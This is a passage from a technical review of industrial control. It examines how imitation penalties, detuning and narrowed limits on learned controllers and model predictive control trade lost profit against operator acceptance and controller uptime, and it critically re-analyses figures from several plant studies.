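They trained their policy with an imitation term like the one above and tried weights between 0.1 and 0.4. They say that loosening the constraint within reason increased the energy saving "to a certain degree", but they give no energy figures for the individual weights. The savings show that a controller held near past operation can beat PID in a working plant, but without those figures, the saving lost to the constraint is unknown.

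Two other restrictions also applied to the policy. The plant received the average of the policy's latest five outputs, which smooths each action over about 20 minutes. Zhan and colleagues do not report energy use without this averaging. Training also penalized actions for which a learned model of the room made inconsistent predictions when run forwards and backwards in time. In a small test room with 22 servers, removing this penalty made cooling less efficient. The penalty does not depend on what operators did, so it can help keep the policy sensible where there are few records. This may be why fairly weak imitation was enough.

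Zhan and colleagues also used the test room to try methods held less closely to past operation. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the records with no imitation term, used relatively little energy but let the cold aisle exceed its limit. So did another method, which lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions instead of penalizing distance from the records. Zhan and colleagues' own controller was the most efficient tested and never exceeded the limit. These methods differ in much more than their constraints, but the results give no sign that dropping the constraint would have saved energy safely.

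Despite the imitation term, the controller did not behave much like its predecessor. PID had left several fans at an almost constant speed for long periods, whereas the learned controller constantly adjusted them. The data center's operator allowed it to run only four units, then six, and finally all of them once the earlier stages had gone well. This staged trial may have done more for acceptance than any resemblance to PID, though Zhan and colleagues did not study how the staff reacted.

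*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses a model to estimate the savings from restricted and less restricted changes, but did not test them in the plant. For one facility in 2023, the predicted savings were 126.8 megawatt-hours without limits, 82.1 with caps on the savings, and 13.4 from changes that passed a reviewer filter. If the unlimited figure is the optimization margin, the caps reduce it by 35% and the filter by 89%.

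These percentages may overstate the real loss, because some of the savings found without limits may exist only in the model. The saving that passed the filter is also uncertain, because it is about as large as the model's uncertainty band of about 14 megawatt-hours (one-sixth of the capped savings). At the study's price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that saving is worth about $800 a year.

Few other plant results are available for comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the building-cooling agent it describes was trained offline because experimenting in an occupied building is expensive and unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

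### Scoring controllers for operators' trust

One result from polymer lines that make automotive parts is mainly about operators' reactions. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their employer, Liveline Technologies, has run in several plants since 2023. It manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. In each pair, a neural network called a digital twin predicts quantities such as melt temperature and part dimensions, and a learned controller is trained against that twin.

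Whenever the system retrains a controller, several reinforcement learning algorithms each produce a candidate. The software tests the candidates on recorded production runs that it kept out of training, and gives each one a score:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × Cpk − 0.5 × |average setpoint deviation|

The reward is higher when the predicted outputs stay near their targets and within their limits. The deviation is the difference between the setpoints that the candidate suggests and those that the plant actually used. Process capability, or Cpk, measures how comfortably an output stays within its limits. For an output with mean μ, standard deviation σ, lower limit L and upper limit U,

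Cpk = min[ (U − μ) / 3σ, (μ − L) / 3σ ]

A Cpk of 1 means the nearer limit is three standard deviations from the mean, and a Cpk of 2 means it is six.

With these weights, raising Cpk by 0.5 adds 0.1 to the score, and an average deviation of 0.2 subtracts 0.1. If the software scales each setpoint from 0 to 1, as it does with other data, that deviation is a fifth of the setpoint's range. Gu and colleagues searched for the combination of weights that best fitted operators' acceptance of policies at one plant. This is unusual and useful, because most designers assume that staying close to past practice makes a controller acceptable.

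As printed, the formula for the deviation term averages the signed differences before taking the absolute value. A controller that sets a barrel 10 degrees hotter than usual for half the day and 10 degrees cooler for the other half would therefore have a deviation of zero, although operators would surely notice. The software also applies the term only when choosing among policies the algorithms have already produced, so the term cannot steer training towards policies that are both familiar and effective, as an imitation penalty could.

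A fixed reference to past practice may still be valuable because these controllers change often. The system retrains each product's models about 3.2 times per quarter, and 78% of retrained models pass their tests, so operators could see up to ten new versions of a controller a year, some produced by a different algorithm. But if the recorded setpoints include those chosen by the previous controller, the reference will move too, and a series of small, acceptable changes could take the controller far from the operators' original practice.

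### The 23% override figure

Gu and colleagues tested the deviation term by switching it off at one facility for six months. Operators then overrode 23% of the deployed policies, even though these met every accuracy and Cpk threshold. The researchers conclude that operator acceptance requires an explicit term in the score.

An override rate of 23% is not possible with the 15 policies tested, since three overrides would be 20% and four would be 27%. The plant may have deployed only 13 of the policies, and operators may have overridden three of those, which would give 23%. Counts this small are compatible with a true override rate anywhere from about 4% to 55%.

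More seriously, Gu and colleagues do not report how many policies operators overrode with the term switched on. If that figure was also around 20%, the term did not improve acceptance. Even if operators had overridden none of 15 comparable policies with the term on, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time if they overrode three without it, and 10% of the time if they overrode four.

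The study also does not define an override, so an operator who corrected one setpoint for ten minutes might count the same as one who permanently switched the controller off. The figure is a share of policies, so it can't be read as uptime, which is a share of operating hours. The company that sells the system funded the study, employed everyone who wrote it and supplied the data from its own dashboards. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the single facility, the small sample and the lack of an outside audit.

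The claim that operators reject some controllers that perform well on paper is still plausible. Gu and colleagues mention an early deployment in which the learned controller's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and the PID fallback took over. That incident supports the idea behind the deviation term, but it can't show how well the term works.

### What a higher Cpk is worth

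The study reports these averages across three facilities:

| | Uncontrolled | PID | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cpk | 2.63 | 3.05 | 3.37–3.81 |
| Constraint violations | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The headline improvement of 28–45% is relative to the uncontrolled case, a simulation in which the digital twin follows the recorded setpoints. Relative to PID, which the plants already used, the improvement is 10–25%. Gu and colleagues compare their controller with both baselines on the same production runs. Since a run happens only once, at least some of the other figures presumably come from the twin too. The twin predicts the direction of change correctly 78% of the time, so modest differences in its Cpk values should be read with some caution.

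There is no Cpk figure for learned controllers chosen without the deviation term, so there is no way to calculate how much the restriction lowered Cpk. With such a figure, the margin loss would depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If dropping the term would have raised Cpk by 0.2, for example, the margin loss would be 21–38% with PID as the baseline and 14–21% with the uncontrolled simulation.

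A loss of Cpk might not cost much money. At a Cpk of 2.63, the nearer limit is 7.9 standard deviations from the mean, and a Gaussian output would cross it less than twice in a million billion samples. Manufacturers commonly require a Cpk of 1.33 or 1.67. The 7% of violations suggests that the average includes some much weaker outputs, or that the outputs are far from Gaussian. Either way, PID had already reduced the violations to zero, so the learned controller's higher Cpk could not reduce them further.

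The plant can make money from the extra Cpk if it moves its target closer to a limit, as with back-off. For example, suppose a plastic part has a wall 2 mm thick with limits 0.1 mm on either side, and the customer requires a Cpk of 1.67. With PID's average Cpk of 3.05, the plant could make the wall 0.045 mm thinner. With the learned controller, it could make the wall between 0.050 and 0.056 mm thinner, which would save about 0.3–0.5% more of the plastic. That could be worthwhile on a large production run, but the learned controller will not move the target itself, because its reward penalizes any distance from the existing target.

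Accepting a lower Cpk to avoid overrides seems sensible for outputs that are already this stable, but the same reduction could mean scrapped parts for an output close to its limit. An average over all outputs does not separate these cases.

### A familiar set of actions in Darmstadt

Work on the Darmstadt heating network tested a different way to keep a learned controller close to past operation. The designers built the controller's set of actions from the old rules. Every three minutes, the controller chose one of three options for each of four devices, including the heat storage, which gave it at most 81 combinations.

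The controller still behaved very differently from the rules. Limiting which actions a controller can take does not limit their order, timing or frequency, so an operator who knows every action may still find the overall pattern strange. An imitation penalty would have discouraged some of this difference, because it penalizes the controller for departing from what the old rules did in each situation.

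The table adds efficiency and runtimes to the results from Lademann and colleagues given earlier:

| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, plant | Learned, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature deviation (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
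| Mean runtime of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The learned controller cost 18% less to operate than the rules in simulation but 4% more in the plant. The plant difference could easily be due to chance. Lademann and colleagues kept heat demand and other conditions the same, but they could not control the storage tank's starting temperature, and a tank that starts hot supplies heat that is not counted in the operating cost. The supply-temperature result is harder to attribute to chance, since the deviation was three times as large.

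The learned controller also ran the heat and power units for longer at a time in the plant than in simulation, averaging 10.8 hours rather than 4.4. An operator who had relied on the simulation would have been misled about how often the units switch.

The team calibrated its simulator against the real network, and over a two-day check the simulated totals differed from the measurements by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Errors of that size may be acceptable in a model of total energy use, but they are about a third of the 18% saving that the simulation predicted. Several of the calibrated values also ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests that they were compensating for something the model did not represent properly. The controller had only an approximate measure of the heat in storage, because each tank had just three temperature sensors.

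### Why a simulated margin is a poor yardstick

The optimization margin is often small compared with total cost, so a modest simulation error can change the margin loss a lot. Suppose a restriction adds 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to operating cost. The margin loss is 12.5% of the simulated Darmstadt margin of 1.6 cents, but it would be 50% if the true margin in the plant were 0.4 cents.

The margin loss formula stops making sense when the learned controller no longer costs less than the rules. The plant costs were 8.6 cents for the learned controller and 8.3 for the rules. If a more restricted version had cost 8.1, it would have been the best of the three, yet its margin loss would have been 167%, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. In such cases it is better to report the costs themselves.

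Simulated margins also tend to be too large. Designers usually try many settings and keep the policy with the best simulated score, which favors policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. The baseline rules get no such advantage, because engineers designed them for the real plant. Lademann, Clement and colleagues note in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that researchers often benchmark advanced controllers only in simulation. The Darmstadt group has released data from its experiments in simulation and on the real system with MPC, a market-based controller and the learned controller (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026, *Supplementary Material*).

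Training on plant records requires no simulator, and Lademann and colleagues plan to try it next. The data-center controller learned this way and kept its advantage in the plant. However, these are only two cases, one success and one disappointment, and their baselines differed. Each cooling unit in the data center had an independent PID loop, so coordinating them was an obvious way to improve performance, whereas the Darmstadt rules already coordinated the whole network.

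Measuring margin loss directly in a plant requires running the unrestricted controller, the controller that owners are least willing to allow. Zhan and colleagues could not test the competing methods in the production rooms for this reason. A plant could instead loosen the constraint in small steps and alternate between settings over comparable weeks, running the old controller in between. Reporting energy use at imitation weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would show whether savings were still rising as the constraint loosened or had leveled off.

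## Economic evidence from detuned model predictive control

Refiners first used model predictive control (MPC) in the 1970s, and engineers often detune it, making it respond more slowly, to suit a plant or its operators. Because plants buy MPC to raise profit, studies of detuned MPC come closer than robot simulations to measuring the financial cost of a restriction.

### How MPC earns money

MPC raises a plant's profit by reducing the variation of an important output and then moving its average closer to a profitable limit. Spinner, Srinivasan and Rengaswamy (2016) point out in *Optimal back-off point determination and controller weight selection for multivariate systems* that profit usually depends on the average operating point, but most methods of assessing controllers examine variation instead.

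Xu and colleagues calculate the two steps separately. They use recorded plant data to calculate how much profit would rise if the averages moved as close to the limits as the existing variation allows. They repeat the calculation with the smallest variation any controller could achieve, and again with no variation. The last result is the ideal gain, and they express the others as shares of it. Zhao and colleagues do the same for a simulated distillation column under MPC, but take the reduced variation from the more realistic LQG curve.

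| | Hydrotreater, plant data | Distillation column, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the averages only | 6.7% of ideal gain | 23.5% of ideal gain |
| Reducing variation as well | 94.8% (theoretical ceiling) | 59.3% |

The hydrotreater removes sulphur and nitrogen from gas oil, and its MPC adjusts 15 inputs to control 41 outputs. Over the 26.5 hours of data, the plant's averages were already about as close to the limits as their variation allowed, so almost all the remaining gain had to come from reducing that variation. The 94.8% figure is based on minimum variance control, which engineers rarely use because it moves the inputs too aggressively. The percentages are also shares of a calculated gain, not of the plant's profit, and nobody retuned the controller to achieve them.

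For the distillation column, Zhao and colleagues checked their calculation by running the simulation at the new setpoints, and the gains were close to those predicted. The best tuning cut the variation of the top product by 28%. Of the two inputs, an operator would have seen the vapor flow from the reboiler vary 49% less and the reflux flow 22% more, so the best tuning was not simply a faster one.

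### Where detuning enters

Move suppression is the most direct way to slow an MPC. Gous (2011), in *A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC)*, explains how it works in one of the oldest forms of MPC. Let e be the predicted errors and A the matrix of how each output responds over time to a step in each input. The moves that minimize the squared errors are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀe. Adding a suppression factor K for each input changes this to

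Δu = (AᵀA + K²)⁻¹ Aᵀe

where K² stands for a diagonal matrix of the squared factors. In the earlier temperature example, a controller that looks one step ahead would then use k = 1/(1 + K²). With K = 0 it corrects the whole deviation, with K = 1 half of it, and with K = 2 a fifth. Those are the three cases priced earlier at €1,645, €1,900 and €2,740 a day. A controller that looks many steps ahead slows down less for the same K, because its predicted errors carry more weight in the sum.

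A slower reference trajectory has a similar effect. The controller aims for a curve that approaches the setpoint gradually, rather than for the setpoint itself. If the curve has time constant τ and the controller acts every T minutes, then k = 1 − exp(−T/τ) in the temperature example, so a time constant of 1.44 T halves the speed. The two settings are interchangeable with a single variable, but they differ in a larger plant because move suppression slows a particular input, while a reference trajectory slows the approach of a particular output. Gous notes that slowing one input also shifts more of the correction to every other input that affects the same outputs.

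In steady operation, both settings cost money mainly because they increase variation, which requires a larger back-off. Narrowing a limit moves the average directly. In the temperature example, operators working by hand kept the average 4 units below the limit, while the full-speed controller needed only 1.645. Suppose the operators are used to their cushion and enter a limit 2 units below the true one. The controller keeps its own back-off from the new limit, so the average settles 3.645 units below the true limit and the margin loss is 85%. Halving the controller's speed caused a margin loss of 11%, which an operator could match by lowering the limit a quarter of a unit.

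Narrowing a limit that the plant never approaches doesn't reduce profit. But if the most profitable operating point lies where several limits meet, narrowing any of them makes that point unreachable, however well the controller is tuned. If operators set an input's upper and lower limits to its present value, the controller can't adjust that input.

A narrower range can also be worth having. *MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2020) studies a simulated central heating and cooling plant that stores hot and chilled water in tanks and reserves up to half of each tank's capacity as a buffer against unexpected demand. Too small a buffer leads to costly corrections when demand is higher than expected, while too large a buffer keeps the plant from using the tanks fully to cut costs. An operator who narrows a limit may therefore be protecting against something the model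 leaves out.

### Narrowed limits on a cracking unit

Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, examined how operators' limits affected a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, where MPC runs the main distillation column. Operators there tighten limits to steady the process during a disturbance and should restore the documented values afterwards, but with 58 limits they can easily forget one.

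To find which tightened limits were expensive, Vargan and colleagues built a steady-state copy of the controller's optimization problem. They solved it with the limits in force, then again with each tightened limit restored. They also tried a shortcut based on Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the optimum would improve if a limit were relaxed by one unit. Suppose a column needs half a tonne of steam for each tonne of feed, feed earns €5 a tonne, and steam costs €2 a tonne. One more tonne of steam allows two more tonnes of feed, which earn €10. Subtracting €2 for the steam gives a multiplier of €8 per tonne on the steam limit.

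The data covered 48 hours. In the hour that Vargan and colleagues describe in detail, seven limits constrained the optimum. Operators had tightened three of them, and the other four were at their documented values. The last column below is the multiplier times the size of the change.

| Tightened limit | Documented value | Operators' value | Multiplier | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 20 | 369 | 368 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
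| Variable 8 | 326 | 316 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Variable 1 | 195 | 191.5 | 93.2 | 326 |

Operators restored the limit on variable 20 after 12 hours. Vargan and colleagues recommend examining the other two limits more closely. Their list ranks limits by multiplier, so variables 20 and 8 rank equally, although the total loss from variable 8 is ten times that from variable 20.

The losses are in the units of the controller's cost function, not money. It also looks suspicious that two limits have a multiplier of exactly 9,999. The model allows limits to be broken at a penalty, and when a limit cannot be met, its multiplier reflects that penalty. The large losses may therefore mostly reflect how strongly engineers chose to penalize violations, rather than how much gasoline was lost.

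The comparison shows that three changes of between 0.3% and 3% can have very unequal effects, which an operator could hardly guess from the screen. The shortcut and the full calculation ranked the limits identically in every hour. Vargan and colleagues conclude that careful tightening rarely changes the structure of the optimum. In this unit, then, operators had shifted the best operating point slightly without forcing the plant into a different way of running.

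### Studies that varied the tuning

Slow control also costs money when a plant switches products, because the plant cannot sell the new product at full price until it meets specification. Jamaludin and Swartz (2015), in *A Bilevel Programming Formulation for Dynamic Real-time Optimization*, simulated such a switch in a process with two inputs and one output. They raised the MPC's move suppression weight in stages from 1 to 20. Every two-minute step within specification earned 100 units, and total returns over the 200-minute run ranged from about 6,000 to 8,000 units. A ten-minute delay would therefore cost 500 units, or 6–8% of the return.

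A second optimizer above the MPC chose the MPC's setpoints every 20 minutes. One version ignored the MPC's slowness and assumed the plant would follow the ideal path. Averaged over the different tunings, it earned 13.3% less than a version that fully simulated the MPC's behavior. A simplified version that still allowed for the MPC's slowness earned only 2.7% less than the full simulation. These percentages compare optimizers, so they don't measure the cost of detuning. But they suggest that some of the money lost with a slow controller is lost because the optimizer chooses setpoints as if the controller were fast.

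The better optimizers compensated for the detuning by holding the output's setpoint at its upper bound of 1.1, above the real target of 1.0, and lowering it as the output got closer. This recovered profit, but an operator might find a deliberately wrong setpoint stranger than the quick valve moves that the detuning removed.

Tighter control does not always increase profit. In *Improvements on Model Predictive Control for a Pulp Mill Process*, Luppi, García and Basualdo (2010) simulated a whole pulp mill and used MPC instead of conventional loops on the lime kiln and the digester, which cooks the wood chips. All 12 of the main variables they list followed their targets more closely than with the conventional loops, but the mill's operating profit was 0.53% lower.

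Luppi and colleagues then retuned the digester's MPC for profit. They halved two of its move suppression weights, raised three others by 50–100%, and changed four of the weights on tracking errors. The mill's profit rose above what it had been under the conventional loops. Heavier suppression of two temperature setpoints reduced steam use in the digester, although one measure of alkali followed its target much less closely. Part of the gain may be specific to the sequence of disturbances, since they tuned and scored the controller on the same one. Move suppression weights penalize movement rather than steam use, and a different week might have required more steam.

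Where the designer applies the detuning therefore matters as much as its overall strength. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* treats the plant's fluctuations as an ellipse around the average operating point. The controller determines the ellipse's shape and direction, so the designer can make it narrow towards the profitable limit and let it spread in directions that don't affect profit. When Xu and colleagues reduced the variation of each hydrotreater variable by 1%, only 7 of the 41 outputs and 3 of the 15 inputs changed the potential profit. By this calculation, an engineer could control the other 34 outputs a little more gently without losing profit, as long as those outputs stayed within their limits.

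Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024), in *Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control at Back-off Operating Point*, convert a controller designed this way into weights for an MPC. They show that the accompanying operating point is also optimal for the MPC if every input is needed to hold the plant at its active limits. If some inputs are left over, the point is still optimal for a linear controller, but the plant could earn more under the MPC at a different point. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* likewise treats the best back-off as dependent on the control system as well as the plant and its disturbances. An engineer who detunes an MPC should therefore recalculate its targets, or the plant will either violate its limits more often or earn less than it could.

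### Should a controller move at the operators' pace?

Kern argues in *Operational performance criteria and the future of multivariable control* that control engineers have been wrong to focus on minimizing error, which leads to aggressive moves and overshoot, because the people who run plants care more about stability. Operating teams usually know from experience and written procedures how fast each input should move, and Kern thinks controllers should use those rates. The other criteria, listed in a panel in Control Global, are a gradual approach to targets and little or no overshoot.

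Kern proposes an algorithm called rate-based control, which moves an input at the chosen rate and measures how quickly the output responds. Suppose a temperature is 3 degrees below its target and rising by 0.5 degrees a minute, and the process takes about 6 minutes to respond. The predicted rise is 3 degrees, so the controller stops moving the input. If the process becomes twice as sensitive, the temperature rises by 1 degree a minute and the controller stops 6 degrees below the target. The algorithm adapts without a detailed model, and Kern notes that it largely imitates what operators did before computers.

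Kern's evidence is that detuning is as common as tuning, and that engineers detune controllers even when their models remain accurate, which they would have no reason to do if the original tuning were right. The article reports no plant trial and no profit figures. Kern probably also has a commercial interest in the argument, since the byline of *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry's missing advance process control metric)* (2020) lists Kern's company as APC Performance LLC.

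An experiment by Gous partly supports Kern. Gous asked eight control engineers, each with at least two years' experience, to tune the same two simulated controllers by trial and error. For one input of a distillation column, their move suppression factors ranged from 0.02 to 100. They agreed more closely on a reactor, where the factors for the first input ranged from 2.5 to 8.5. Gous attributes the spread to experience, personality and the lack of an agreed definition of good control. If the "proper" speed of an MPC depends this much on who tuned it, the pace operators already use is a reasonable place to start.

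One objection to slow tuning is that it wastes the investment, because a plant pays for the models, tests and engineering whatever speed the controller runs at. Gous complains that engineers often deal with problems during commissioning by suppressing moves too heavily, which leaves the controller badly tuned. In the temperature example, if the project cost €800,000 and the plant runs for 350 days a year, the controller pays for itself in just under a year at full speed. At half speed it takes about six weeks longer, and at k = 0.2 about ten months longer. The objection therefore applies mainly to heavy detuning.

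Gous also warns that model error can make a fast controller unstable, as in the temperature example. He considers an overly slow controller far better than having to explain why the plant began to cycle. The profit lost to a slow controller is spread over months, so it is less obvious than an oscillation, which everyone in the control room notices.

The two sides are closer than Kern suggests, because the usual MPC objective already penalizes both errors and moves. Engineers can also enter the operators' preferred rates as firm limits. APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning* lists a limit on the rate of change and a penalty on change as separate settings. The penalty slows every correction, while the limit affects only large ones. In the temperature example, limiting moves to 2 units would restrict the full-speed controller on about 5% of steps and cost roughly €10 a day, compared with €255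 for halving k.

A cap of this kind would suit an operator who worries about sudden large moves, but it would do little for one who is annoyed by constant small adjustments, and it would slow recovery from a rare, severe upset. The operators' rates may also be slower than necessary for an MPC, because a person who adjusts one input at a time has to wait to see the effect of each change, while an MPC can adjust several inputs together so that their side effects cancel.

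### Slowing moves in only one direction

Shell's patent *System and Method for Superior Performance with Respect to Best Performance Values* (Amrit, Carrette and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise in which the controller slows down when its moves reduce profit and keeps its normal tuned speed when they increase it.

An ordinary MPC calculates the best steady operating point and then penalizes distance from it equally in both directions. Suppose the best sustainable value of an output is 10, but higher values earn more and the limit is 12. With a squared penalty centered on 10, values of 9 and 11 both incur a penalty of 1, so the controller moves the output away from 11 as readily as from 9, even though 11 earns more. The patented controller centers the penalty on the most profitable value within the limits, here 12. A value of 11 now incurs a penalty of 1 and a value of 9 incurs a penalty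 of 9, so the controller is pushed away from 9 much more strongly than from 11.

If the penalty is centered on a value that the plant cannot sustain, the outputs might settle in the wrong place. The method therefore shifts the center by the smallest amount that makes the controller settle at the correct steady target. The patent presents no plant results, so the extra profit is unknown.

This arrangement slows half of the controller's moves at little or no cost in profit, but operators may want the other half slowed instead. The profitable direction usually leads towards a limit. An operator who fears breaking a limit would probably prefer a controller that approaches it slowly and retreats quickly, and the patented method tends to do the opposite. Engineers could add a cap on the rate of approach, but this would reduce the profit somewhat.

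### The missing plant trial

No public trial appears to have run one MPC at two speeds in a working plant and reported the money earned at each. The hydrotreater and cracking-unit studies use plant data but calculate the gains and losses rather than measuring them. The column, pulp mill and product-switch studies are simulations.

The benefit figures that suppliers publish compare a plant with advanced control to the same plant without it. Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, quotes a systems integrator who says that pushing a process against its constraints brings clients "huge benefits". Industrial Plant (2015) reports that advanced control reduced the standard deviation of product quality by 35%. These figures describe a controller at the speed its engineers chose. If a detuned MPC earns €1 million a year, the same controller might have earned €1.05 million or €2 million at full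 speed, and readers cannot tell which from the published figure.

An MPC project also changes parts of the plant other than the controller. Mark Darby, a consultant interviewed by Control Global, says that engineers should repair sticking valves before testing the plant. The interviewers add that building the models often leads at once to better setpoints, instruments and valves. A before-and-after comparison includes the gains from all of these improvements in the MPC's benefit. When prices or production goals change as well, Darby says, engineers may have to estimate how the plant would have run without MPC, including how close to its limits it would have stayed. The calculated benefit then depends heavily on that estimate. Suppliers also have little reason to publicize disappointing projects.

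The missing trial could be short. In the temperature example, the standard deviation is 15% larger at half speed than at full speed. Detecting that difference takes about 200 independent readings per setting, or a little over eight days per setting if a new disturbance arrives every hour. The plant would also have to recalculate its targets for each speed.

### From MPC to learned controllers

The link between variation, back-off and profit depends on the plant and its limits, so it applies to a learned controller too. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) sets the back-off for an MPC with a partly learned model. The method simulates the controlled process many times with random disturbances, records how far each constrained variable strays, and scales the back-off up or down until the process stays within its limits as often as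 required. A designer could use the same procedure for a learned policy. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) also tests candidate back-offs statistically, and lists model and estimation errors among the reasons for needing them. A learned policy that copes badly with such errors would need more back-off, which could cancel the profit from its better decisions.

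The size of the losses carries over less well to learned controllers. A typical industrial MPC calculates its targets and moves separately, so an engineer can slow the moves without changing the targets. A learned policy that maps measurements straight to actions determines both at once, so a smoothness penalty can change the plant's operating point as well as how quickly the plant reaches it. Economic MPC is more similar to such a policy. *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (2025) describes a version that minimizes operating cost directly, without following a setpoint, and softens its limits with penalties, much as a reinforcement learning reward does.

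Operators and engineers also have fewer ways to adjust a learned policy. An engineer can change an MPC's move suppression while the plant runs and change it back the next day. Changing a learned policy's smoothness penalty requires training and testing a new policy. Filtering the policy's output is quicker, but it adds a delay that was not present in training.

Limits raise the same difficulty. An MPC takes each limit as a numerical input and applies any new value at its next calculation. A learned policy responds to a changed limit only if the designer made the limits inputs and varied them during training. Otherwise, an operator worried about a high temperature can't lower the limit by a few degrees and has to override the policy or switch it off.

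## Whether higher uptime recovers the lost performance

A controller adds value only while it is on. Operators may leave a gentle, familiar controller running through a night shift when they would have switched off one that earns more per hour. The familiar controller could then earn more over a year, provided the extra running time makes up for its lower hourly margin.

### The break-even rule

Let M be the average hourly gain of an unrestricted controller over the baseline, and let L be the margin loss from a restriction. The unrestricted controller has an uptime of U0 and the restricted one has an uptime of U1. While either controller is off, the baseline controller runs the plant and the gain is zero. Averaged over all available hours, the unrestricted controller gains U0 × M and the restricted one gains U1 × (1 − L) × M. The restriction pays when

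L < 1 − U0/U1

M cancels out, so the rule is the same for a small dryer and a whole refinery.

Suppose the unrestricted controller runs 77% of the time and the restricted one 86%. The restriction then increases total margin if it reduces the margin earned while running by less than 1 − 0.77/0.86, or about 10.5%. Both percentages are averages from old industry surveys of different groups of plants, and nobody has shown that familiar moves explain the difference, so the result is only an illustration.

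On the automotive polymer lines, operators overrode 23% of the policies chosen without regard to past setpoints. If an overridden policy earned nothing and operators never overrode a restricted one, U0 would be 77%, U1 would be 100%, and the restriction could lose up to 23% of the margin and still break even. Both assumptions favor the restriction. The override rate comes from a very small sample, so the true break-even loss could be much smaller or larger.

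The rule also gives the uptime needed to offset the performance loss reported earlier for each restriction. The table assumes that the unrestricted controller would run 77% of the time.

| Restriction | Margin loss | Uptime needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature controller slowed by a tenth (k = 0.9) | 0.4% | 77.3% |
| Three-leaf tree for the same temperature | 8% | 84% |
| Temperature controller at half speed (k = 0.5) | 11% | 86% |
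| Temperature controller at a fifth of full speed (k = 0.2) | 47% | Over 100% |
| Distilled tree for Frontier's cooling towers | 73% | Over 100% |

Higher uptime cannot make up for a restriction's margin loss if that loss exceeds 1 − U0, where U0 is the fraction of time operators run the unrestricted controller. If they already run it 95% of the time, the loss can be at most 5%. Higher uptime could make up for the slowest temperature controller's loss only if operators ran the full-speed version less than 53% of the time, and for the cooling-tower tree's loss only if they ran its neural teacher less than 27% of the time.

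### Where the uptime figures come from

*Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports both survey averages, 86% uptime from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon. Its author, David Shook, was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers. The article cites a spring 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, so the averages are at least 24 years old. They also describe MPC and similar systems rather than learned controllers.

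Shook also writes that MPC and plant-wide optimizers commonly lose half of their original value within three years, and that plants often start a very similar project again within five. This claim, which goes back to a 2003 conference paper by Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling, describes a common outcome, not an average. The lost value includes poor performance while the controller is on as well as hours when it is off.

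A gloomier figure comes from Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020), in which Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally say that about 65% of projects without regular model maintenance are off by their second or third year. They cite Shook's article, a private communication from 2018 and a 2008 report by the consultancy ARC. Shook describes four paths that MPC applications take:

| Share of applications | Outcome |
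|---|---|
| 25% | Fail within months |
| 40% | Fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring |
| 25% | Keep delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring |
| 10% | Deliver increased benefits, with support and monitoring |

The top two rows add up to 65%, which is probably where the later figure came from. Shook gives no source for the shares. They cover all applications, whereas Mayo and colleagues apply the 65% only to unmaintained ones. The paths also favor the kind of product Matrikon sold.

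These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 65% of controllers had failed and the surveys had counted each one as off, average uptime could not have exceeded 35%. So the Shell and Solomon averages must leave out abandoned controllers or come from much better-maintained plants, unless the 65% is too high.

Newer public averages for uptime are hard to find. In 2017 Solomon Associates launched a worldwide comparison of plants' automation, but the announcement came before any results. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2010 survey in which 33% of Japanese MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem. The survey confirms that the trouble persisted, but it didn't measure uptime. There seems to be no public average for learned controllers.

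### Why operators switch controllers off

Much of the lost time has little to do with how unfamiliar a controller looks to operators. *Performance Monitoring for Model Predictive Control Maintenance* (Modén and Lundh, 2013) suggests that faulty sensors and actuators may cause most drops in performance. A sticking valve, for example, disrupts familiar and unfamiliar controllers alike. Shook cites studies in which 40–80% of a plant's basic control loops could have worked significantly better.

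Models also go out of date, often within a couple of years according to Modén and Lundh, who worked at the equipment maker ABB. A fouled heat exchanger can be enough to make a model outdated. Business conditions also change, and a plant that was selling everything it could make may later need to cut costs at a lower production rate. The best operating point then moves to a different set of limits, where nobody has tested the controller.

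Operators may also switch off a controller because nobody has explained it to them, which Boder thinks is reasonable. Boder has met some who missed the training because they were on leave, and others who normally worked outside and were covering for a colleague in the control room. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. Operators also tend to switch off a whole controller when one part misbehaves, so a large controller loses more hours than several small ones would. According to *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), they sometimes return to old habits within months, and sometimes blame the controller unfairly for an incident.

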